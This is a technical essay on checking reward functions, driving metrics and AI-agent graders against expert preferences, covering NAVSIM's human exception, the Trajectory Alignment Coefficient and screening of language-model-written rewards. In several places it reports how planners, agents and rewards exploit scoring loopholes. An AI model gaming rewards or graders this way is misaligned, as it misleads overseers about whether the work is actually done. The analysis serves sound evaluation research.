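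The exception would also settle many of the lane-versus-progress pairs in *DriveCritic*, which uses the formula without it. When the human left the lane, both trajectories would get full marks for lane keeping, and the human's would score higher for its extra progress. The role-reversed pairs would not change, because the human kept to the lane. The progress-only pairs would not change either, because the exception applies only when the human scores exactly 0, and a cautious driver who scores 0.7 for progress still loses points.

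The exception gives the human full marks for any rule the human fails completely, so checking the score against human driving no longer reveals a badly chosen rule through lost points. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the human 100% for both lane keeping and traffic lights on navtest. A tester who looked only at those figures would conclude that human drivers never have trouble with either rule.

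That human row is also inconsistent, giving an EPDMS of 90.3% when its separate terms combine to about 94%. This is probably because the software calculated the total before applying the exception. Guo and colleagues describe a September 2025 correction to NAVSIM that recalculates the total afterwards. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks scores from before the correction with an asterisk. Anyone comparing a system with a human needs to know which version produced each score.

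Cao and colleagues warned that the exception could hide important failures, since human driving isn't always a good standard for safety. To measure how much it can hide, Guo and colleagues studied a file of training labels that applies the same exception to 16,384 possible trajectories in each scene. In a typical scene where the human failed lane keeping, 14,391 of those trajectories also failed, and the exception changed all of those failures to passes.

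Few of the excused trajectories copied the human's. At their farthest, they were typically 6.1 metres from the lane centre, compared with 1.4 metres for the human, and about 85% went farther than the human had in the same scene. So when a human driver moves over a little to pass a parked van, the scoring also excuses a system that strays several metres.

The other rules limit the effect of this exception. About 66% of the excused trajectories also left the drivable area, which still brings the whole score to 0. A narrower exception would be better, measuring lane keeping from the human's path instead of the lane centre, because it would allow the human's manoeuvre without allowing everything else. When Guo and colleagues measured it this way, 64% of the excused trajectories still failed.

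### When the human reference is wrong

The exception also depends on the simulator reproducing the human's drive correctly. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, found that it failed to do so in a software setup that met NAVSIM's documented requirements. They tested a planner called Ignore-All, which drives straight ahead and receives no information about other road users.

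| | EPDMS in the faulty setup | EPDMS with the faulty step bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore-All | 79.6% | 13.3% |
| Replayed human | 74.0% | 88.9% |
| PDM-Closed | 67.1% | 86.2% |

The fault was in a calculation that estimates the car's velocity before the simulation. It became numerically unstable and sent simulated cars far off the road, with a median error of 7.2 kilometres for the human drives. The simulated human therefore failed the rules for the drivable area, direction and lane keeping in nearly every scene, and under the exception no planner was penalised for breaking them. Ignore-All came out ahead on the remaining terms.

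The numerical fault started the problem, and the exception turned it into high scores. When Wei and colleagues replaced only the faulty calculation on a set of 450 scenes and left the exception on, Ignore-All went back to last place, so the exception alone doesn't produce the higher ranking.

Scoring the human drives without the exception would have exposed the fault immediately. According to Guo and colleagues, average scores fell almost to zero when Wei and colleagues switched the exception off in the faulty setup. Readers would have doubted that trained drivers leave the road in nearly every scene, but a score of 74% looks plausible. A tester should first score the human drives with the exception off, then investigate any rule the drives fail unexpectedly often. This also applies outside NAVSIM, because an evaluation tool from the Autoware Foundation has copied the exception for every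 term but extended comfort.

### Human recordings against rule-based planners

Comparisons between replayed humans and rule-based planners go back to nuPlan, the dataset and simulator from which NAVSIM takes its scenes. In nuPlan, the other vehicles can either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car under test. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that simple rule-based methods did surprisingly well. Their planner, PDM-Closed, won the 2023 nuPlan competition, scoring about as well as the replayed human when other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and clearly better than the human when they reacted.

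The second result provides little evidence about human driving, because a replayed human can't respond when the simulated traffic does something new. If the car ahead brakes earlier than it did in the recording, the replayed car drives into it, which a real driver would not do. Recorded traffic is a fairer test of the human driver, because everyone else behaves as they did around that driver.

PDM-Closed's method for scoring its own candidate trajectories later became the basis for PDMS, and NAVSIM still scores a system's progress relative to PDM-Closed's. In March 2026, the planner led NAVSIM's leaderboard for difficult scenes, with an EPDMS of 56.6% against 54.5% for the best submitted system. It has exact information about the road and other vehicles, which the camera-based systems lack. On the original scenes, it passed extended comfort only 36% of the time.

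Cao and colleagues tested a shortened EPDMS on 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score. This is good evidence that the less compute-intensive test can substitute for the longer simulation. But both are rule-based scores with similar terms, so their correlation doesn't show that either agrees with people.

Camera-based systems now match the human's PDMS. Guo and colleagues give the published human score on navtest as 0.948. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, measured 0.948 for a planner called DrivoR and 0.949 for a version that searches for higher-scoring trajectories. The human lost some of the missing 0.052 through sensible caution, and a system can gain those points by being less cautious, so an equal score doesn't show that it drives as well as a person.

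PDMS can also give full marks for something no careful driver would do. Zhu and colleagues made 42 pairs of trajectories that were nearly identical on every scored term, except that one of each pair went the wrong way along the road. The wrong-way trajectories covered an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, but the average difference in PDMS was about 0.00002, because driving direction has no weight in the score. Human recordings alone would not have revealed this, because drivers who keep to the correct side get the same score whether or not wrong-way driving is penalised.

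## Measuring partial agreement between a reward and an expert

A reward fails the preference-ordering test whether it ranks one pair wrongly or all of them. A designer choosing between two faulty rewards, or checking whether the latest edit helped, needs a number for how much of the ranking is right. Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) for this. It is 1 when the returns order every pair as the expert does and −1 when they reverse every pair.

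### Counting the pairs

To compute the TAC, a tester takes the pairs of trajectories that an expert has compared and works out both returns for each pair. A pair is *concordant* if the trajectory the expert prefers has the higher return, and *discordant* if it has the lower one. A pair can also be *tied*, because the expert is indifferent or because the returns are equal. The TAC combines the counts with Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of how similar two rankings are:

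TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of concordant pairs, and Q is the number of discordant pairs. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only in their returns, and Y₀ is the number that tie only in the expert's judgement. Pairs that tie in both are excluded.

Without ties, the formula reduces to (P − Q)/(P + Q), the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement. For example, if DriveCritic's test pairs had no ties, the 41.4% agreement between EPDMS and the annotator would give a TAC of about −0.17.

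Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the TAC with four options for a car. One is a gamble, which they can include because the TAC can compare expected returns as well as single ones.

| Option | Return | Order by return | Likely human order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrives with 90% probability, otherwise crashes | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

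Four options make six pairs. Five are concordant, and the gamble against the parked car is discordant, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The reward ranks the three certain outcomes correctly and is wrong only about risk. Its indifference point is 50/60, or about 0.83, so a 90% chance of arriving is enough to favour driving. Adding a few gambles to the ranking makes the TAC reflect accepted risk as well. However, people may find a 10% chance of a crash harder to judge than a drive they can watch.

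A tie lowers the TAC less than a reversal does. If the crash returned −90, the gamble and the parked car would both return 0, and the TAC would be 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91.

Recording a disputed pair as a tie is harmless in a pass-or-fail test but not in the TAC. The pair counts towards Y₀, and any reward that gives the two trajectories different returns scores lower, however well it does on other pairs. Leaving disputed pairs out is better, and the formula allows this because the expert doesn't have to compare every pair.

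### Changes to a reward that leave the TAC alone

The TAC depends only on the order of the returns, so multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't affect it. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect it either if all runs have the same length or go on forever. Otherwise, the constant changes the returns of longer runs more, which can change the order.

It is less obvious that the TAC ignores *potential-based shaping*, a widely used kind of reward shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might rise as a car nears its destination. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

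γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

It has been known since 1999 that this extra reward doesn't change which policy is best. Muslimani and colleagues prove that it also preserves the whole ranking if the trajectories start in the same situation, and that without a shared start it may not. The proof takes only a few lines. Over T steps, the extra reward adds up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

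because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term with γ^T shrinks to nothing. The shaped return is then G′(τ) = G(τ) − Φ(s₀). For two trajectories A and B that start in states a₀ and b₀,

G′(A) − G′(B) = G(A) − G(B) − (Φ(a₀) − Φ(b₀))

If a₀ and b₀ are the same state, the last bracket is zero and the order can't change. If they differ, a designer can reverse the order by making Φ(a₀) large enough. Suppose A returns 5 and B returns 3. With a potential of 4 at a₀ and 0 everywhere else, A returns 1 and B still returns 3, so B now ranks above A.

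Most driving runs end, and the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) then matters, as the sum for a finite stretch in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* shows. Without discounting, the CARLA reward's one point per metre of progress is exactly potential-based shaping, with a potential equal to minus the distance left to drive. A car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route ends 500 metres closer to the destination than a parked car, so it keeps 500 points of shaping, which is nearly all of its lead over the parked car in the audit.

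The fix is to set the potential to zero in every state where a run can end, including by running out of time. Each drive on that route would then receive the same 1,000 points from this term, wherever it stopped.

### Measures that need a correct reward

Earlier measures compare one reward function with another. EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, does this in two stages. It first strips out any potential-based shaping by adjusting the reward for each transition (a state, an action and the next state). The adjustment subtracts the average reward available from the first state and adds the discounted average available from the next, along with a constant, so that the potentials cancel. It then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a large sample of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

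EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, and 1 for exact opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that a useful distance must be able to reach 0 for rewards with different values, because those rewards can still have the same best policies.

EPIC's sample may include transitions that can't happen, such as a car jumping across town in one step, and a learned reward can assign them almost any value. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes DARD, which uses knowledge of how the environment changes from step to step to avoid this problem. In *STARC* (2023), Skalse, Motwani and colleagues define a family of distances that also ignore differences that average out over the possible next states.

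These distances have guarantees that the TAC can't have, because it covers only the ranked trajectories. A small EPIC distance between two rewards limits the loss from using the best policy for one when the other is right, even if the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss for STARC, and show that EPIC has neither once the comparison covers all policies, not just the best ones.

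But DARD and STARC, like EPIC, need a trusted reward to compare against. When none is available, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* suggests comparing rewards from different methods or data and trusting the larger clusters more. This seems risky for rewards engineers write by hand, since seven of the nine driving rewards in the audit had the same fault.

The TAC uses the expert's ranking instead. A second reward can also supply the ranking, and researchers often use the true reward this way in experiments where they know it. For instance, Kharyal and colleagues found that their learning method gave the highest TAC of five methods on two of three simulated robot tasks, but on the third it gave 0.60 while another method gave 0.88.

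*LEMUR* (2026) learns several objectives at once from preferences. It reports the TAC alongside a step-by-step correlation because a reward can score individual steps well and still rank whole behaviours in the wrong order. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prefer the TAC to a trained policy's performance because the TAC covers all the trajectories in the test set, while a trained policy mostly reflects the highest-ranked ones.

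An example from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* shows why the ranking below the top outcome matters. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A and looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome. The TAC for this reward is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, so computing it before training would have given a warning.

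### Choosing between two rewards in the grid world

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the TAC helps people choose a reward for Hungry Thirsty, the grid task in which many of Booth and colleagues' participants had gone wrong. They recruited 11 practitioners with research experience in reinforcement learning. Each participant studied an expert's ranking of 12 runs, with video clips, and then chose between two reward functions. Participants made four such choices under each of three conditions. The study counted a reward as better if agents trained on it did better at the real task, averaged over three learning algorithms and a range of settings.

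| | Rewards only | With the TAC | With the TAC and a plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better reward | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Reported workload, from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

The plot showed the expert's rank for each run next to its rank under the reward, so participants could see which runs ranked differently.

With only the rewards to look at, six of the 11 participants did no better than guessing, and three made no mistakes. Participants took about half as long with the TAC, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the runs.

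Eleven people is a small sample, but everyone worked under all three conditions, so differences in skill matter less than they would if each condition had a separate group. A larger concern is that the study's design favored the TAC, because it used the task's own score both in place of an expert and to determine which reward was better.

In 11 of the 12 pairs, one reward was also much better than the other. Agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger out of 200, while those trained on the better one averaged about 30 to 52. A participant could do well by picking the reward with the higher TAC, without understanding either reward.

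The 65% is perhaps the more interesting figure. In those 11 pairs, the worse reward has the familiar fault of giving points for being hungry but not thirsty. Experienced people often missed this fault, though it is visible in the four numbers if you know to look for it.

### Tuning eight weights for Lunar Lander

Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than setting the weights of one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The reward has eight weighted terms. Four are for changes in distance from the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact, two are for using the side and main engines, and two are for crashing and for landing safely.

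This time one of the researchers supplied the preferences by watching 148 pairs of video clips and choosing the better clip in each. Participants saw 15 of the pairs and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied.

Both groups could see the returns their current weights gave to the two trajectories in every pair. The six people in one group also saw the TAC. The five in the control group had enough information to count the wrong pairs, but had to do it themselves.

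The researchers then trained landers on each person's final reward and counted how often the landers touched the pad with at least one leg, over 125 attempts per reward. The average rate was 0.63 for the group with the TAC and 0.20 for the control group (p = 0.042). Reported workload was about 30% lower with the TAC, at 2.81 compared with 4.07 on the seven-point scale.

| Saw the TAC | TAC of final reward | Landings on the pad |
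|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.81 | 99% |
| Yes | 0.76 | 100% |
| Yes | 0.75 | 60% |
| Yes | 0.73 | 17% |
| No | 0.68 | 0% |
| No | 0.64 | 99% |
| Yes | 0.62 | 100% |
| No | 0.61 | 0% |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0% |
| No | 0.41 | 0% |
| No | 0.24 | 0% |

The control group's average of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.20, which is what one near-perfect score and four zeros would give. If a second person in that group had also scored near-perfectly, the same test would give a p-value of about 0.13. The test was also one-sided, meaning it tested only for an improvement, and a two-sided test of the actual results gives about 0.08. The result is encouraging, but it depends heavily on one or two people.

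The TAC did expose the crudest mistakes. The three lowest scores belong to rewards with a weight of the wrong sign: two participants rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad, and one gave it 20 points for crashing. (One of the three could see the TAC and submitted the reward anyway.)

A TAC in the middle of the range is a poor predictor of how training will turn out. Rewards with TACs of 0.61 and 0.62 led to landing rates of 0% and 100% respectively. The simulator's default reward also has a TAC of only 0.62, although landers trained on it reached the pad every time. One likely reason is that the expert ranked failures too, preferring a quick crash to a long hover that would inevitably end in one. A reward can rank many such pairs differently from the expert and still rank a good landing first.

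The reward with a TAC of 0.73 and 17% success gives 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else, so the lander gets no guidance before it lands. It also gives the full 1,000 points for a safe landing beside the pad.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tested more directly whether the TAC predicts the outcome of training. They had already trained racing agents on many different rewards, and an AI model that can interpret video had judged which of two agents drove better. They computed each reward's TAC from a limited number of these judgements and checked whether the reward with the higher TAC in each pair had produced the preferred driver. It took around 100 judgements for the predictions to become comfortably better than guessing. Fifteen fully ranked trajectories would give 105 pairs, but these overlap heavily and so carry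 less information than 105 separate pairs.

Ma and colleagues also changed the calculation to the average reward per step because their recordings differed in length. That suits a race, where each lap is much like the last, but it would be a bad choice for the driving audit. Under the CARLA reward, the completed drive and the one that crashes halfway both average about 1.67 points per step. Averaging removes the effect of the reward lost after the crash, which had put the completed drive well ahead.

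### One reversed crash barely lowers the score

The TAC counts every pair equally, so swapping two good drives that differ by a little harsh braking lowers the score as much as swapping a crash and a parked car. In a long ranking, either swap lowers the score only slightly.

Suppose an expert ranks 20 trajectories, with the parked car second to last and a crash last. A reward that swaps only those two orders 189 of the 190 pairs correctly, so its TAC is (189 − 1)/190, or 0.989. The score is nearly perfect even though the reward gets the most important comparison in the set wrong.

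An even worse reward could rank the crash above all the other trajectories but order the rest correctly. With n trajectories, this reverses n − 1 pairs, and the TAC is 1 − 4/n.

| Trajectories ranked | Pairs | TAC if the crash swaps with the parked car | TAC if the crash comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.970 | 0.667 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.989 | 0.800 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.9996 | 0.960 |

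A reward that ranks a crash first among 20 trajectories would have a TAC of 0.80, about as high as the best hand-tuned reward in Lunar Lander. Ranking more trajectories makes the TAC a steadier estimate of overall agreement, but it also makes a single serious ranking error harder to detect from the score.

The score also depends on the mix of trajectories. If five of the 20 were crashes and the reward ranked all five above the other 15, it would reverse 75 pairs and the TAC would fall to 0.21. Two testers could therefore correctly calculate 0.80 and 0.21 for the same faulty reward. A TAC is useful for comparing rewards on the same set of trajectories, but there is no general threshold above which a reward is good enough.

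A tester can avoid the worst of this by first naming the pairs that a reward must get right, such as every pair that compares a crash with the parked car. The tester then rejects any reward that gets one of these pairs wrong, before looking at the TAC. Listing the reversed pairs next to the score also helps. In the grid-world study, 73% of participants liked the version with the plot best. One said the plot showed exactly which trajectories were out of place, and two others disliked the TAC alone because it gave too little detail.

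### Soft-TAC: training a reward on the score

Even with the TAC to guide them, the Lunar Lander participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore automated the search. A learning algorithm can't work on the TAC directly, because the score stays flat until a pair changes order and then jumps. Their version, Soft-TAC, replaces the jump with a smooth curve. For each pair of trajectories A and B it computes

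y × tanh(α(G(A) − G(B)))

and averages the results. Here y is 1 if people prefer A and −1 if they prefer B, tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and α sets how steep the curve is. As α grows, the average approaches the TAC. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues used Soft-TAC to learn how much to reward progress along the track, from 1,429 pairs of laps in which the faster lap was the preferred one. Agents trained on the result averaged 270.7 seconds for their best lap across 552 cars, compared with 277.7 seconds for cross-entropy, the usual method of learning from preferences, and 276.0 for the game's default reward.

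The difference comes from how the two methods treat pairs that the reward gets badly wrong. These pairs keep a strong influence on training under cross-entropy but have almost none under Soft-TAC, because its curve is flat at both ends. This helps when the label is a mistake. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of a very steep curve, random labelling errors don't change the best solution as long as each label is more likely right than wrong. But if the reward ranks a crash far above a parked car, Soft-TAC may leave the pair that matters most uncorrected.

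The TAC of a learned reward can also be a poor guide to how agents trained on it behave. The two methods' racing rewards had almost the same TAC, 0.97 and 0.965, although one typically weighted progress about 15 times as heavily as the other and its agents were seven seconds faster. For a timid driving style, the Soft-TAC rewards had a TAC of about −0.27, meaning they ordered more of the labelled pairs incorrectly than correctly. The agents trained on them still drove timidly, averaging 1.0 collisions per race compared with 4.4 under the default reward.

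## Screening rewards written by language models before training

Language models can write reward functions as code much faster than anyone can test them by training. The usual method is to ask for several candidates, train a system on each, keep the best one and ask for improved versions of it. More candidates help, as Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. When they went from one candidate per round to eight on two simulated robot tasks, the average success rate rose from 0.20 to 1.0.

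Writing candidate rewards with a language model costs almost nothing, but training on them takes many hours. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained on 80 rewards for each of its simpler robot tasks and up to 512 for the harder ones. On a machine with four graphics cards, this took about 9 hours per simple task and 40 hours per hard one. Using the language model for one of the simple tasks cost about 32 cents.

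Rejecting bad candidate rewards before training would save nearly all the computation spent on them. One way to test candidates without training is to rank stored trajectories by their returns.

### The Gran Turismo filter

Ma and colleagues built a system that writes rewards for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 from a one-line instruction to win races while following the rules and being a good sport. It runs for four rounds, each with five steps:

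1. A language model, GPT-4o, writes ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of simpler terms.
2. A filter computes the TAC of each reward, the score for how well its ranking matches a set of preferences, and keeps the top five.
3. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on each of the five, for a fifth of the usual training time.
4. A second model, GPT-4.1, compares every pair of the five agents, using video and driving data. Its ten verdicts determine the best agent and join the set of preferences that the filter uses in later rounds.
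5. A person watches the best agent and writes comments, which go back to GPT-4o with that agent's reward code.

The filter therefore checks each new reward against an AI model's opinion of previously trained agents and uses no human driving. The opinions are reasonably good. Ten people who knew the game judged some of the same pairs, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74% of the time, while the people agreed with each other 79% of the time. When GPT-4.1 was given only video, its agreement fell to 63%.

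A full-length training run takes about ten days on one A100 graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so a shortened run should take about two days. Training on all ten rewards in all four rounds would take about 80 days on that equipment, and the filter cuts this to 40.

Ma and colleagues ran the whole system ten times, then trained agents at full length on each final reward. They compared these agents with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent whose reward was designed by reinforcement-learning experts and game designers, and with a human expert who regularly ranks in the top 5% of players. In each test, the agent started last of 20 cars in a four-lap race. They counted an agent as finishing last if it spent more time off the track or touching other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

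| | Runs within the limits | Runs that placed better than GT Sophy | Best agent's average distance to the first car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round, no filter | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| No human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy | – | – | 318 m |
| Human expert | – | – | 549 m |

The full system can match a carefully hand-designed reward but usually doesn't beat it. The distances come from the best of ten runs, so they somewhat overstate how well the automated systems perform.

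Ma and colleagues never removed the filter alone, so none of this shows that the filter helped. The version with one reward per round had no filter, but it also trained a fifth as many agents and had none to choose between. The version without human comments is more informative, because it kept the filter and used a language model's comments instead. Seven of its ten final agents still broke the limits on contact and leaving the track.

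The filter also had far fewer than the 100 or so comparisons that the TAC needed to predict training results. In the first round it had none, so its choice of five rewards was arbitrary, and in the next three rounds it had 10, 20 and 30. Ma and colleagues accept that the filter probably contributed little. The ten runs collected 400 comparisons in total, so a designer who kept the comparisons from earlier runs would soon have enough. Even 100 may be too low, because the comparisons used to compute the TAC came from the same 400 that it was then used to predict.

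Another of their experiments suggests that a close match on stored trajectories doesn't guarantee that a reward will train a good agent. They took two machine-written rewards that had trained poor agents and adjusted the weights until each reward correlated almost perfectly with the best machine-written one. After retraining, one agent improved, while the other finished higher but collided more than the match would suggest. A reward's resemblance to GT Sophy's was also only weakly correlated with the agent's finishing position (−0.177, where first place has the lowest number).

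### PROF: one expert recording against the rest

*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) deals with systems that must learn entirely from recordings, without trying anything out. The data are one expert trajectory and a large set of recordings of unknown quality, with no rewards attached. *PROF* judges a candidate reward on the expectation that the expert trajectory should score at least as high as any other recording and higher than a noisy copy of itself.

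To make the noisy copies, they add small random errors to the expert's recorded observations and actions. The typical error is 5% of how much each quantity normally varies in the recording. They leave the last step alone, because it often shows whether the task succeeded. The score for a reward, which they call the dominance score, is

S = (U + N) / 2

where U is the share of the other recordings with a return no higher than a threshold λ, and N is the share of the 10,000 noisy copies with a return below λ. With one expert trajectory of return R, the threshold is

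λ = R + 0.01 × |R|

The extra 1% allows for other recordings that are about as good as the expert's. If a reward puts 90% of the recordings and 80% of the noisy copies under the threshold, S is 0.85. Computing S takes a few minutes.

The language model first writes five rewards. It then sees the rewards with the highest and lowest S, explains why one is better, and uses that explanation to write five new versions. After one or two rounds, the reward with the highest S labels all the recordings, and an ordinary learning algorithm trains on them.

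Sun and colleagues tested PROF on D4RL, a standard collection of robot datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. The table shows the total score in each group for PROF, the benchmark's own reward, and SEABO, which rewards each step for being close to the expert's.

| Datasets | Benchmark's own reward | SEABO | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (9) | 692.4 | 713.3 | 724.8 |
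| Ant robot in a maze (6) | 378.0 | 400.8 | 409.4 |
| Robot hand (8) | 116.4 | 153.6 | 150.1 |

PROF's lead over SEABO comes to less than one point per dataset, while results on a single dataset often vary by several points between training runs. Its lead over the benchmark's own reward is larger, at about four points per dataset. (Sun and colleagues also report an average improvement of 102.3% on the robot hand, but one of the eight percentages behind that average is a rise from 0.1 to 0.5, which counts as 400%.)

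The "expert" in most of these tests was the recording with the highest return under the benchmark's own reward, so it wasn't always very good. In one running dataset it scored only 45. On that dataset, using the learning algorithm TD3+BC, PROF's reward produced a policy that scored 54.3, compared with 45.9 for SEABO. This is an advantage of ranking over copying, since a reward that ranks a mediocre demonstration above worse behaviour can still rank better behaviour above the demonstration.

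Sun and colleagues leave out the obvious ablation, as with the Gran Turismo filter. They don't compare the top-ranked reward with one picked at random from the same five. Their closest experiment tests how many rounds of rewriting to use.

| Rounds of rewriting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 686.4 | 724.8 | 719.1 | 700.0 |
| Ant robot in a maze | 397.8 | 405.8 | 409.4 | 404.4 |
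| Robot hand | 129.2 | 124.4 | 150.1 | 130.6 |
| All | 1,213.4 | 1,255.0 | 1,278.6 | 1,235.0 |

PROF always picks the reward with the highest S from all those written so far, so S can't fall from one round to the next. The overall total after training rises for two rounds and then falls, and all three groups do worse after the third round than after the second, so by then a higher S no longer means better training. The score seems somewhat useful for sorting early drafts, although the rewriting may explain the gains.

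### How a reward can pass on surface features

Sun and colleagues found in the code that, for a two-legged walking robot, the third-round reward added a penalty for any change in the torso's height or angle, which has little to do with walking forward. The penalty raised S, but the trained policy scored 77.8, down from 82.4 with the first-round reward.

The noisy copies probably explain why the penalty raised S. The random errors make the recorded torso height jump from one step to the next, while the real recording is smooth. A penalty on these jumps therefore separates the noisy copies from the real recording almost perfectly, whether or not the robot is walking well. The copies also don't show what a clumsier robot would do, because nobody replayed the altered actions. They are the expert's own run with errors added.

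The 1% allowance leaves a larger loophole. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for every step, whatever the robot does, and every recording lasts 1,000 steps. The expert's return is 1,000, so the threshold is 1,010. All the other recordings and noisy copies also return 1,000, which is below the threshold, so this useless reward gets a perfect S of 1. A language model is unlikely to write exactly this reward, but it may well include a large bonus for staying upright, which has a similar effect because it makes the returns differ by only a small percentage. Requiring the expert's return to exceed the others by a margin would close the loophole.

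A test based on returns will also miss some plain mistakes. The walking reward has a term labelled as progress that measures the change in speed. Like the terms of the CARLA reward, it almost cancels out over a whole run, so the mistake hardly affects any return.

Adding more kinds of bad behaviour to the recordings would help more than adding noisy copies. For example, if the recordings include a robot that holds its torso perfectly steady but goes nowhere, a reward that gives smoothness too much weight will rank that robot too high.

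### RF-Agent: rating a reward against an imagined expert

RF-Agent needs no demonstration. It prompts the language model to imagine how an expert would carry out the task, describe the expert's movements, and rate from −1 to 1 how well the reward's code fits that description. Gao and colleagues describe the rating as the likelihood that training on the reward will produce an expert-level policy, but they prompt the model only to rate similarity.

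The rating doesn't save any training either, because RF-Agent computes it after training on the reward. Its purpose is to help decide which reward to develop further. RF-Agent arranges its rewards in a tree, in which each new reward grows out of an earlier one, and at each branch it follows the option with the highest value of

trained result + λ × (bonus for rarely tried options + rating)

The trained result runs from 0 to 1 and also takes account of the rewards derived from this one. The rating is rescaled to the same range. The weight λ starts at 0.4 and falls steadily to 0, so the rating can add at most 0.4, and only near the beginning. The rating should be most useful then, because the first rewards for a hard task often all have success rates near zero, so their trained results give the search no basis for choosing among them.

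RF-Agent as a whole works well, averaging 2.68 with GPT-4o on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where the human-written reward gets 1 and training directly on the task's success measure gets 0. One task, opening a cabinet, accounts for much of this, and the other six average about 1.34. Gao and colleagues concluded from an ablation on three tasks that the self-check helps the search. They don't compare the ratings with how the rewards performed after training, so the rating is untested as a screen.

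A language model could easily screen a reward before training by comparing it with how it predicts an expert would do the task, since this requires only the code. Lee and colleagues suggest that their system could examine its rewards in a similar way, which might catch a fault that success rates miss. In one of their tasks, a simulated humanoid had to push a package to a target with its hands. Early in the search it reached full success by leaning its torso against the package, and an AI model rated how well it followed the instruction at only 0.30 out of 1. The self-check might have flagged a reward for moving the package forward by any means, because it doesn't closely match how an expert would push with both hands. However, if the language model misinterprets the task when it writes the reward, the expert behavior it predicts will probably reflect the same error. A recording of a person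 doing the task could expose that error.

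## Testing graders for AI agents with expert solutions and empty answers

For an AI agent that repairs software or handles customer requests, the reward usually comes from a grader, which is a program or another model that inspects the finished work. Graders for coding and terminal tasks mostly give a single score at the end of the run, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The return is then that score, so a preference-ordering test needs no arithmetic. The grader must pass a competent person's correct solution and fail an empty answer. It must also pass other correct solutions, even if they look nothing like the first one, which is much harder to check.

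### How benchmarks build in the basic checks

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from problems that developers of open-source Python projects have already fixed. The agent gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. The grader then runs two sets of tests, which OpenAI calls FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the untouched code and pass with the developers' fix, so every task has both basic checks built in. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch changes that break something else.

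In Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, each task's author also writes a script that solves it. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide to writing such tasks, requires two automatic runs. The "Oracle" run applies the author's script and must pass, which shows that the task can be solved. The "NOP" (for "no operation") run changes nothing and must fail. If it passes, the tests may not be running.

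*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) also requires the reference solution to get full marks reproducibly on every hidden test case. In *Anchor* (2026), the agent, the reference solution and a run that takes no actions all start from the same state and go through the same grader. Trajectories in a preference-ordering test similarly need a common start.

A reference solution can fail even when the grader is correct, for example because a dependency is missing or the solution script contains a mistake. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 4.0 in *Veritas* and found that the reference solution failed on 22 of 66 tasks. They attributed these failures to their own setup and dropped the tasks, along with 11 others that gave no verdict or would not build. This was cautious, but it left half of the tasks unaudited.

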